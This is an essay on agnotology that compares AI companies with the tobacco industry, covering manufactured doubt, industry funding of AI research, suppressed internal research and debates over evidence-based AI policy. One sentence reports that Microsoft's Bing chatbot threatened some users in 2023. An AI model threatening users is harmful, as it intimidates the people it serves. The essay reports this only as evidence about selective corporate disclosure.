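# Agnotology and the tobacco parallel: do AI companies manufacture ignorance?

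## Proctor's idea of agnotology and what the tobacco industry did

Agnotology is the study of how people and institutions create, maintain or undo ignorance, whether by design or through neglect and secrecy. Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford University, named the field. Its best-known example is the American tobacco industry, which spent decades telling smokers that nobody had proved cigarettes caused cancer. Since about 2020, a number of writers have compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, but they disagree about what the AI companies are supposed to be hiding. Some point to the AI industry's control over research money, data and access. Others point to the doubt that companies cast on the dangers of AI. Still others argue that loud alarm about distant catastrophe draws attention away from harms already under way. Judging any of these comparisons requires knowing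 fairly precisely what the tobacco companies did and how much of it they did on purpose.

### Three kinds of ignorance

In the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), the book that launched the field, Proctor complains that philosophers have a discipline for knowledge but hardly a word for its absence. He sorts ignorance into three kinds and concedes that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary.

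Ignorance as a *native state* means not knowing something because inquiry has not yet reached it. For example, we know nothing about time before the Big Bang, and no one is to blame for that. Scientists value this sort of ignorance because they can use it to decide where to look next.

Ignorance as *selective choice* arises because looking at one thing means not looking at another. Proctor's example comes from his co-editor, Londa Schiebinger. European ships brought home the potato, and quinine for malaria, but not the knowledge of plants that women in the colonies used to end pregnancies, such as the peacock flower. European governments wanted larger populations, so they had no use for this knowledge. Proctor thinks it quite possible that nobody decided to suppress it.

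Proctor calls ignorance a *strategic ploy* when people who know something deliberately keep others from knowing it. During the Second World War, researchers discovered magnetic stripes on the seafloor, which turned out to help in finding submarines. The military kept the stripes secret until the 1950s, and Proctor argues that geologists could otherwise have accepted continental drift years earlier. He also includes trade secrets in this category, so a strategic ploy doesn't have to involve lying.

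Only the strategic ploy requires intent, and much of the later argument about AI depends on this distinction. If critics show that an industry's money has left some question unstudied, they have shown structural ignorance, a gap left by what gets funded, measured or opened to study. They need further evidence to show that the industry wanted the gap. Proctor admits that the border between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is often unclear, and popular use of "agnotology" tends to erase it. Simon Chapman, a tobacco-control scholar and a friend of Proctor's, explains the word as meaning deliberate lying and deception, which leaves out two of Proctor's three kinds of ignorance.

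The linguist Iain Boal coined the word "agnotology" from Greek roots in 1992 at Proctor's request. Proctor put it in a footnote to his book *Cancer Wars* (1995), and it stayed obscure until the 2008 volume. That volume's successor, Proctor and Schiebinger's *Ignorance Unmasked* (2025), applies the approach to the gun, sugar and meat industries, and to deepfakes and the algorithmic spread of misinformation.

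### The campaign

By the early 1950s the evidence against cigarettes was reaching ordinary smokers. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The following year doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital in New York showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers, and newspapers across the country reported the result. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway to describe the industry's response. The heads of six large tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and at a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, the industry settled on a plan to fight science with science.

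In January 1954 the tobacco companies published the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers that disputed the evidence that smoking was harmful and promised to pay for research into smoking and health. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, under the geneticist C. C. Little, would spend the money. In its first year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that played up the favourable findings and questioned the rest. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* recounts that the companies renamed the committee the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer.

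Very little of the research the Council funded concerned smoking. *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, a published dialogue with Galison and Proctor, puts the Council's spending between 1954 and the 1990s at $450 million. The money supported more than 7,000 papers, most of them in fields such as virology, genetics, immunology and biochemistry. Much of it was good science, and at least ten of the scientists the Council funded went on to win Nobel Prizes. The Council generally let grantees publish their findings. The bias was in the choice of problems, and Proctor compares the grantees to miners paid to dig where the paymaster knows there is no gold. The companies could then say that they were studying the question and that more research was needed.

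This is selective choice used as a strategic ploy. Proctor shows that the bias is visible only across the 7,000 papers as a whole, not in any single one. Its purpose is visible only in the companies' private documents, where executives called the Council a "front" and a "shield".

A second body, the Tobacco Institute, founded in 1958, did the lobbying and publicity. In its monthly newsletter, which went to hundreds of thousands of physicians, the Institute suggested causes of lung cancer other than tobacco, such as viruses, air pollution, heredity and the feather mites on pet birds. One headline from the 1960s read "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Institute, described the aim in a memo as creating "doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

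The most famous line in the record, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 document that Proctor credits to Brown & Williamson and some web pages credit to R. J. Reynolds. The archive supports Proctor's attribution. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces the nine pages to the Brown & Williamson collection and names Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor at that company, as the likely author, though only as an educated guess. The two firms later merged, which may explain the confusion. The document was only a proposal to print text defending smoking in the company's advertisements, and the company later tested such advertisements for its Kool brand on focus groups. It is very clear evidence of how one firm's marketing staff thought, but the case that the whole industry acted together rests on other papers.

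### Everyone knew, and nobody had proof

When smokers began to sue, tobacco companies used historians to defend their past conduct. Proctor (2006), in *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, examined the historians who testified for the companies between 1990 and 2002 and found that the defence had two parts. The first, common knowledge, was that people have always known cigarettes are harmful, so the companies had no need to warn smokers, who had only themselves to blame if they fell ill. The second, open controversy, was that doctors still had honest doubts long after the 1950s, so the companies acted responsibly when they said that nothing was proved.

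The two halves seem to contradict each other. The industry's experts reconcile them by separating folk wisdom from scientific proof, much as people may use a healing herb for generations before medicine confirms that it works. Proctor objects that this account leaves out the industry's own part in producing the controversy. According to The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians*, company lawyers have since largely dropped the argument about scientific controversy and now rely on the claim that everybody knew.

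By 2005 at least 36 academic historians had testified for the tobacco industry and three had testified against it, including Proctor. He is therefore a participant in this history as well as its historian, and his experience as a witness shows in his language ("conspiracy", "black arts"). But his factual claims mostly rest on the companies' own documents, which anyone can now check.

Polls from 1966 count against the idea that everybody knew. In a Harris poll that year, two years after the Surgeon General's report, fewer than half of American adults regarded smoking as a "major" cause of lung cancer. In surveys for the US Public Health Service, only 46% thought there was any way to prevent the disease. Proctor adds that most Americans in the 1950s had heard that smoking causes lung cancer, just as they had heard stories about captive aliens, but that hearing a claim is different from believing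 it.

The polls cannot show how much of the disbelief the industry caused, because nobody polled a country in which the companies had kept quiet. During a 2002 deposition, the defence showed Proctor some evidence against the industry's influence, a 1970s industry document suggesting that the public had little confidence in tobacco companies compared with medical groups. Proctor replied that a fraud is still a fraud when nobody falls for it. That answers the legal point, but how much the industry changed public belief remains an open historical question.

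In *Golden Holocaust: Origins of the Cigarette Catastrophe and the Case for Abolition* (2011), Proctor argues that cigarette companies caused the epidemic of smoking deaths, through the design and marketing of cigarettes as much as through the corruption of science. He concludes that governments should end the manufacture and sale of cigarettes. Part of his case is that most American smokers say they want to quit. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2012) highlighted this point when discussing the book, because talk of a "war on smokers" treats smokers and cigarette companies as having the same interests. Chapman considers *Golden Holocaust* and Allan Brandt's *The Cigarette Century* (2007) the two seminal histories of the subject.

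### The archives and the judgment

Historians know all this in such detail because courts forced the companies to hand over their files. About six million once-secret documents became public in 1998, the year of a large settlement between the companies and US states. Hirschhorn, in *The Tobacco Industry Documents*, puts the total at more than 35 million pages. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) now keeps them in a library that has grown to about 150 million pages, including papers from other industries such as chemicals and fossil fuels, according to Akselrad and Proctor (2026) in *INDRA*. Akselrad and Proctor warn against taking such papers at face value, because some corporate memos are honest internal assessments and others were written with a future lawsuit in mind. No comparable archive of internal documents exists for AI companies.

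The files also supported the US government's 1999 lawsuit against the major cigarette makers under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written to fight organised crime. The trial opened in September 2004. The court had already fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its senior people had broken an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

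In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler held in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* that the defendants had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers "in most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. She found that they had falsely denied the harms of smoking from at least 1953 until at least 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she also found they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted. She found one defendant, Liggett, not liable. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the cigarette makers' liability and most of her order but sent four points back to the trial court. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

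Kessler accepted that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report. She nevertheless dated the campaign of false denial to the 1950s, because the companies were already acknowledging in internal documents the link they denied in public. Manufactured doubt usually means a deliberate effort to make a well-supported finding look unsettled, but Kessler found deceit even before the science was settled, because what the companies told people differed from what they knew.

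Kessler also described the research more harshly than Proctor, who remarked that grantees could publish what they liked. In a passage that Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reprinted, she described lawyers who told scientists what research to do, vetted their papers and paid "friendly" witnesses out of research grants. The two accounts are compatible if they concern different funding. Her opinion deals separately with the Council's "special projects", in which lawyers were directly involved.

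### How true results can mislead

None of this settles whether the campaign changed what people believed. Policy might have moved slowly even without it, because smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and the companies were generous political donors. Weatherall and colleagues took up this problem. They couldn't replay the 1950s without the campaign, so they built a computer model in which they could add or remove a propagandist.

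In the model, scientists choose between two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists don't know at first whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist tries whichever option looks more promising a fixed number of times, shares the results with neighbours in a network, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Policymakers start out doubtful about B and run no trials themselves, but listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and tries to keep the policymakers in favour of A.

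With *selective sharing*, the propagandist passes on only those genuine, independent results that happen to favour A. Suppose B really succeeds 60% of the time, but a policymaker thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 40%. Twenty honest teams each run a study of ten trials. Each study has a 0.166 probability of showing fewer than five successes by chance, so about three of the twenty will wrongly favour A.

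Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by the same amount. A study with four successes and six failures therefore divides the odds by 1.5², or 2.25. If the policymaker hears about only three such studies, the odds fall to 1/1.5⁶, or about 0.088 to 1, and belief in the truth drops from 50% to about 8%. All twenty studies would contain about 120 successes and 80 failures, which would multiply the odds by 1.5⁴⁰, or roughly eleven million, and make the policymaker nearly certain of the truth. Nobody in the example has faked anything, and the policymaker has reasoned correctly from the studies they heard about.

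In the full model, policymakers also hear from scientists directly. Across a wide range of settings, the scientists still converge on the truth while the propagandist makes the policymakers nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers do better when they consult more scientists, when the real difference between the options is large, and when individual studies are big. In the example above, running a hundred trials per study instead of ten would cut the share of misleading results from one in six to about one in sixty. Adding more scientists to the field can make matters worse if each policymaker still listens to only a few of them, because the propagandist has more misleading results to pick from.

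With *biased production*, the propagandist pays for studies and publishes only the helpful ones. This works best with many tiny studies. A single study of B with a thousand trials would almost certainly reveal the truth. But if the propagandist runs a thousand studies of one trial each, about 400 will show B failing, and the propagandist can publish only those. Weatherall and colleagues found that selective sharing often works better than biased production, although it interferes less with the science. Outright fraud is riskier than either and often less effective.

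The model shows that such a strategy can work on careful people, but it does not estimate how much difference the real campaign made. It also leaves out the Council's main activity, decoy research. Most of the Council's 7,000 papers were not about the question at issue. Decoy research changes which questions get answered, and the model cannot represent this effect because all its studies address a single question.

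Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who has no stake in the outcome and tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers were still slower to accept the better option than the evidence warranted.

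## The view that AI companies control what gets studied and known

Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, applies Proctor's term to AI more directly than anyone else. She has lectured on what she calls *algorithmic agnotology* since March 2025. In the abstract for her April 2026 lecture, printed in Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), she defines it as "the exploitation of technical complexity to obscure accountability" and to make AI systems seem inherently inscrutable.

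Nelson's argument depends on distinguishing *epistemic* uncertainty, about things more research could reveal, from *stochastic* uncertainty, about things no amount of research could reveal in advance. She thinks AI companies blur the two, so that things they have chosen not to investigate or publish seem unknowable.

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so nobody can predict exactly how it will answer a question about voting, but anyone can ask the question a thousand times and count the wrong answers. Nelson (2026) recounts in *Field Theory* that she, the journalist Julia Angwin and the technologist Rina Palta put questions about US elections to five widely used chatbots, which routinely gave inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers.

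Alondra Nelson's abstract for her April 2025 lecture, in Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025), lists AI companies' methods as technical obscurantism, selective transparency and presenting AI's limits as mysterious when they are systemic. A LessWrong post, *When the Black Box Problem Becomes the Default Message*, summarises a 2026 version of the talk and gives examples of what companies know but keep back: unpublished research, the results of red-teaming (testers trying to make a model misbehave), internal monitoring logs, and safety information released only on the day a model launches, too late for outsiders to comment before the launch. Sengul-Jones (2025), in *Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology*, reports that Nelson told her Seattle audience that AI companies are following the pattern of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries.

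The distinction is useful, but some of the ignorance about AI fits neither half of the accusation. Nelson calls opacity "a political and economic strategy" and argues that systems stay hard to question because opacity is profitable, but she also says in the same essay that companies deploy systems they do not fully understand. A company can't hide an explanation of its model's behavior that it doesn't have, although it may deserve blame for selling the model anyway or for not looking harder. Her evidence also comes from company statements, news coverage and scholarly work, whereas the tobacco historians had the companies' private memos. Critics can use her framework to question any particular gap in knowledge, but they still have to show case by case that a company wanted the gap. Ray and Nolan (2025) argue more broadly in *Artificial ignorance* that private funding and the growing use of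 AI in science are together making research more opaque and less accountable.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

Nelson is mostly concerned with what companies disclose, while an older line of criticism concerns whom they pay. Its founding text is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla, then at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla, then at Harvard Medical School. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous tobacco ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. The Abdallas took from the literature on tobacco four aims that the industry pursued by funding universities, and looked for matching conduct by 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

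The tobacco industry funded research partly to look responsible. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, its defenders showed jurors a list of all the universities and medical schools that the industry's research council had supported. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the council to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's influence on society. Some of the partnership's non-profit members concluded that they had no power in it and served mainly to make it look legitimate. The human rights group Access Now left, saying it had not seen the partnership change how member companies behaved.

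Tobacco companies also wanted influence over the decisions and events of the universities they funded. Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The AI examples are milder. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics or fairness workshops at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser with a current or recent position at a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on financial services that featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

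The industry's third aim was to shape the questions that individual scientists asked. Here Abdalla and Abdalla rely mainly on their own count of who had taken company money. The last aim was to find and use sympathetic academics. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, once cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. That is a fair example of the practice, but it is a single letter and it was not about AI's dangers.

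For the count, they listed the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and searched the professors' public web pages and CVs for company awards, grants, fellowships and jobs. If a professor had posted too little information to tell, they recorded "unknown".

| Faculty at the four universities | Yes | No | Unknown | "Yes" among known cases | "Yes" among everyone |
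|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science, direct company funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI, direct company funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one AI ethics paper, direct company funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| All computer science, any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| At least one AI ethics paper, any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

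The 97% in the last row is 32 of 33 people. It excludes another 16 whose financial ties nobody could determine. If none of those 16 had a tie, the share would be 65%, and if all of them did, it would be 98%. For direct funding of all computer science faculty, the same reasoning gives a range from 29% to 73%. "Any financial tie" also includes a summer internship or a doctoral fellowship from decades earlier.

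The table also counts against the suspicion that companies sought out the people most likely to criticise them. Companies had directly funded 58% of the ethics group with known funding, and also 58% of the AI researchers. They seem to have paid AI researchers in general, many of whom had written at least one paper on ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because they saw that commercial interest in AI could explain the pattern.

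They made a second, smaller count of commentary in *Nature* and *Science*. Of 17 position papers on the social effects of AI, ten (59%) had an author with a past or present tie to one of the companies. Gnewuch and Ruas, whose own study comes next, seem to repeat this figure without the sample size. They cite earlier work as showing that 59% of papers on AI ethics in "top AI journals" have such an author, which sounds like a survey of a whole literature.

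Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies meant to influence academia, since no lawsuit has made the companies' internal documents public. They think funding distorts research even if nobody intends it, because people who need grants learn what gets funded. In one passage they go further, writing that large technology companies are "able to decide what will and won't be researched". Their count of grants cannot establish that, and they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors went on to study.

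### Company money in published research

A larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025), covers AI research as a whole, using about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It identifies company funding from each paper's funding acknowledgements, which is stricter than counting authors who work at a company. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%.

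Funding one paper in ten hardly amounts to controlling a field, but 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than they cited other papers, a difference of about 2%. The figures are a lower bound, because authors don't always acknowledge funding and companies such as OpenAI publish much of their work on their own websites. The data exclude NeurIPS and everything after 2022, so they miss nearly the whole period since ChatGPT's release.

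The best evidence on undisclosed ties concerns social media, not AI models. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from, worked for or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period (three to five years).

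About half of the articles (49%) had such a tie, but a tie was visible in the published text of only 20%. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Most authors had none. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support, and researchers with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also looked at editors and peer reviewers. Editors with recent company ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and the published articles disclosed none of those ties. The journals named only 82 reviewers, of whom 30% had recent ties. From these rates, they estimate that only about one paper in five was free of ties among its authors, editor and reviewers. This estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate as named ones, so it is much less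 certain than the 49%. The other counts are probably too low, because a check of editors' CVs found that the public records showed only 14% of the years in which editors received company funding.

Company ties were also unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. This could be because companies prefer studies that put the responsibility on users, or because researchers who run experiments on sharing need more help from the platforms. The study cannot establish whether company support changed researchers' interests or went to people who already had those interests.

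### Honest researchers, peer review and products

Most of the critics accept that company funding does not by itself make a finding biased. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain how company money can skew a field without changing any result, a process they call *industrial selection*. (O'Connor also helped to build the propagandist model described earlier.) Suppose ten researchers want to know whether a product harms teenagers. Five run experiments lasting a few weeks, which tend to miss harms that develop slowly, and five follow users for years. A company funds only the first five and doesn't have to ask them for anything. With the funding, they publish more, get promoted and train more students, and eventually short experiments become the normal way to study the question.

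A company that does its own research can also influence its findings through ordinary choices of method. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. In a joint study of the 2020 US election, Meta's researchers and academics corrected for testing many outcomes at once. They estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The probability of such a result arising by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so they reported no significant effect. The result would have been significant under the first study's 10% threshold. The complaint is about the inconsistency, since correcting for many tests is good practice.

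Researchers studying other industries have compared findings by funding source. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and that reviewers with soda industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Abdalla and Abdalla and Gnewuch and Ruas show how much company money there is in AI research, but neither study makes that comparison. The claim that this money changes conclusions about AI's harms still rests on analogy with other industries.

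Peer review offers limited protection against company influence. While drafting their paper, Abdalla and Abdalla often heard colleagues cite it as a safeguard. They reply that medicine also has peer review but has never treated it as a cure for conflicts of interest. Reviewers can catch a bad argument in a submitted paper, but they can't detect papers that were never written for lack of funding. According to the social media study, reviewers may also have industry ties.

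The strongest objection is that companies fund AI research because they sell AI. The tobacco industry had no commercial use for the virology and genetics research it funded, and its memos record another reason for the spending. Google has an obvious use for research on language and vision. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, those two subfields accounted for 31% and 27% of company-funded papers. They are also the largest of the five subfields studied, so company funding roughly matched the distribution of research across the field. The categories are too broad to show whether companies avoid research into harm, but the data show no sign of decoy research.

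Still, a product motive is enough to leave gaps in research. A company that funds whatever improves its products will pay for little work on topics such as how those products affect people who never chose to use them. This is what Proctor calls selective choice, and it produces structural ignorance even if no one intends it. The evidence on outside funding supports this reading, but not the stronger claim that companies create ignorance on purpose.

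Researchers depend on the companies for access to data as well as for money. Several of the AI safety and ethics experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research, but the study also stresses the value of the companies' skilled researchers and their data from millions of real users. An independent scholar who wants to know how people use a chatbot usually has to ask the company that runs it. Abdalla and Abdalla call critical work nearly impossible without such access, and conclude that academics who want to do good must expose themselves to a conflict of interest.

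### Research inside the companies

AI companies' own staff hold much of what anyone could know about the companies' products, but they generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had good legal reasons to keep it private. Critics can point to something closer to a deliberate choice here, because a manager must decide whether to release a particular paper.

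An early AI example comes from Google, where leaked documents from 2020 show the company telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and requiring those who worked on certain topics, such as the effects of AI, to consult its policy and public relations teams. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that Google similarly vets its grants to universities, but they have no direct evidence of it. Also in 2020, Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper, while Google said that she had resigned. The paper appeared in 2021 and became one of the best known in the field, so any attempt by Google to suppress its argument failed.

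The most serious allegations are against Meta and concern virtual reality and social media. In 2025 four current or former staff gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the staff reported that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used its headsets. Meta answered that any deletions were meant to protect the privacy of minors. If the staff are right, the advice not to collect data is a clear case of ignorance as a strategic ploy, because a company cannot be forced to hand over data it never recorded.

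At OpenAI, the dispute has been over economic research. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which prepared for highly capable AI, and moving its economic researchers elsewhere. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which drew on WIRED's reporting. Unnamed sources said at least one other member of the team had left. The wider accusation was that OpenAI had played down AI's negative effects on the economy.

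Cunningham's complaint deserves weight because he was on the team. But outsiders cannot learn from a farewell message and unnamed sources what the unpublished work would have shown. They cannot tell whether the company is publishing favorable findings and withholding unfavorable ones, as the propagandist does in biased production, or declining to publish weak or speculative papers.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. It defends the firings and alleges that the three broke its trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the researchers had been involved in investigating a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that they answered the company's allegations in a public letter.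 The researchers say their dismissal will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Both sides could be partly right, since a company may have good grounds for dismissing someone and still make its remaining staff less willing to speak up.

Proctor counts trade secrets as strategic ploys even when nobody lies. By that standard, AI companies plainly create this kind of ignorance whenever they withhold test results or training data to protect their business. But to show that AI companies behave as the tobacco companies did, critics would need a case in which a company knew of a particular harm from its AI and told the public otherwise. No such case has yet emerged from the disputes at Google and OpenAI.

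## Two opposed views of how companies talk about AI risk: too much doubt or too much alarm

Tobacco companies funded research and also argued their case to the public. Two groups of critics think AI companies are repeating this public campaign. One group says that companies and their allies cast doubt on AI's dangers so that governments will delay regulation. The other says that AI executives play up the most distant dangers so that governments will neglect the harms AI already does.

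### Asking for more evidence

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, made an early version of the argument about doubt in 2018. He separated sceptics of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, into those who want to understand the question better and those who want a political result. He traced politicised scepticism about risky but profitable products to the tobacco industry of the 1950s. He admitted that someone can make a single statement for both reasons.

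In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) applied the tobacco comparison to SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Newsom vetoed the bill, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues were responding to the view that far-reaching AI rules should wait for strong empirical evidence of the risk they address, a view its supporters call *evidence-based AI policy*.

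They mainly object that the existing evidence is a skewed sample of the risks. Companies disclose selectively. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can readily test whether a model insults an ethnic group, but subtler associations in how it describes people from that group are harder to detect. And a record of past harms can't include a kind of accident that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

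Researchers' backgrounds can also leave gaps. Casper and colleagues point out that Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, so it can miss caste and religious conflict in India. Most of these gaps are structural ignorance. The accusation that AI companies manufacture doubt is separate and rests mainly on history.

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the identifying words removed and ask readers to guess which came from the AI debate. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". In a 2024 letter, Lofgren allowed that AI's risks might justify precaution but added that "current evidence suggests otherwise".

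The three sound alike, but the doctor was speaking a year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, and so was asking for evidence that already existed. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI models would cause mass casualties. The same request for more evidence can be obstructive or sensible, depending on how much evidence already exists. Casper and colleagues have no internal documents like those Judge Kessler relied on, and they warn against drawing conclusions about people from quotations out of context.

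Their complaint about conflicts of interest is better documented. In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The statement listed its 17 authors by university, but Casper and colleagues found that five also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say which. Most of the group published on the subject again in July 2025 and this time named company ties, including those of Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica, two of the five.

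Policymakers deserved to know about those ties from the start. But the ties don't show that the argument was wrong or that the companies had anything to do with it. Another of the 17 was Alondra Nelson, who accuses AI companies of hiding behind complexity and would be unlikely to join a campaign on their behalf.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think governments should consider evidence, and they want rules that generate it. Such rules resemble a nutrition label, which only requires a food company to tell customers what is in the packet, whereas a ban on an ingredient limits what the company can sell. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay bans and similar limits on AI. For rules like the label, they think thin evidence is a reason to act sooner, because the rules would supply the missing evidence.

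They list 15 such measures, including requirements that developers register their most advanced systems with the government, let outsiders assess the risks, and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

One of their reasons for compulsory record-keeping is directly relevant to agnotology. They quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who notice a possible danger in a design and email a supervisor, because an opposing lawyer may one day read the email to a jury. A company with no duty to keep records is therefore safer if it puts nothing in writing. Mandatory documentation would remove some of the incentive not to know.

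Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that large companies have already promised to do the most demanding ones voluntarily. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. They say this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

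### The case for a high standard

The people Casper and colleagues criticise can reply that they asked for much the same things. Bommasani and colleagues applied their high standard only to "highly committal" policy. In the same statement they called for more transparency from developers, a possible registry of capable models, and an early warning system, because they expected much riskier models "in the near future". Casper and colleagues answer that these proposals gave regulators no particular role, and that their milestones were too vague to tell when they had been met. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it does not show that the statement was an attempt to deny risk.

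Several of the same people later moved closer to their critics. Li co-led the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, and Rishi Bommasani helped write it. In that report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say that evidence includes predictions as well as observed harms. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. They use tobacco as their example of what goes wrong when companies can keep their research on risks private, and they recommend disclosure rules and protection for whistleblowers. They say explicitly that they are not suggesting AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a narrower law focused mainly on transparency.

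The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with Casper and colleagues more deeply. Their subject is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a risk estimate that nobody can justify. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid strike from thousands of small ones. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases and no accepted theory, so they rely on their own judgement.

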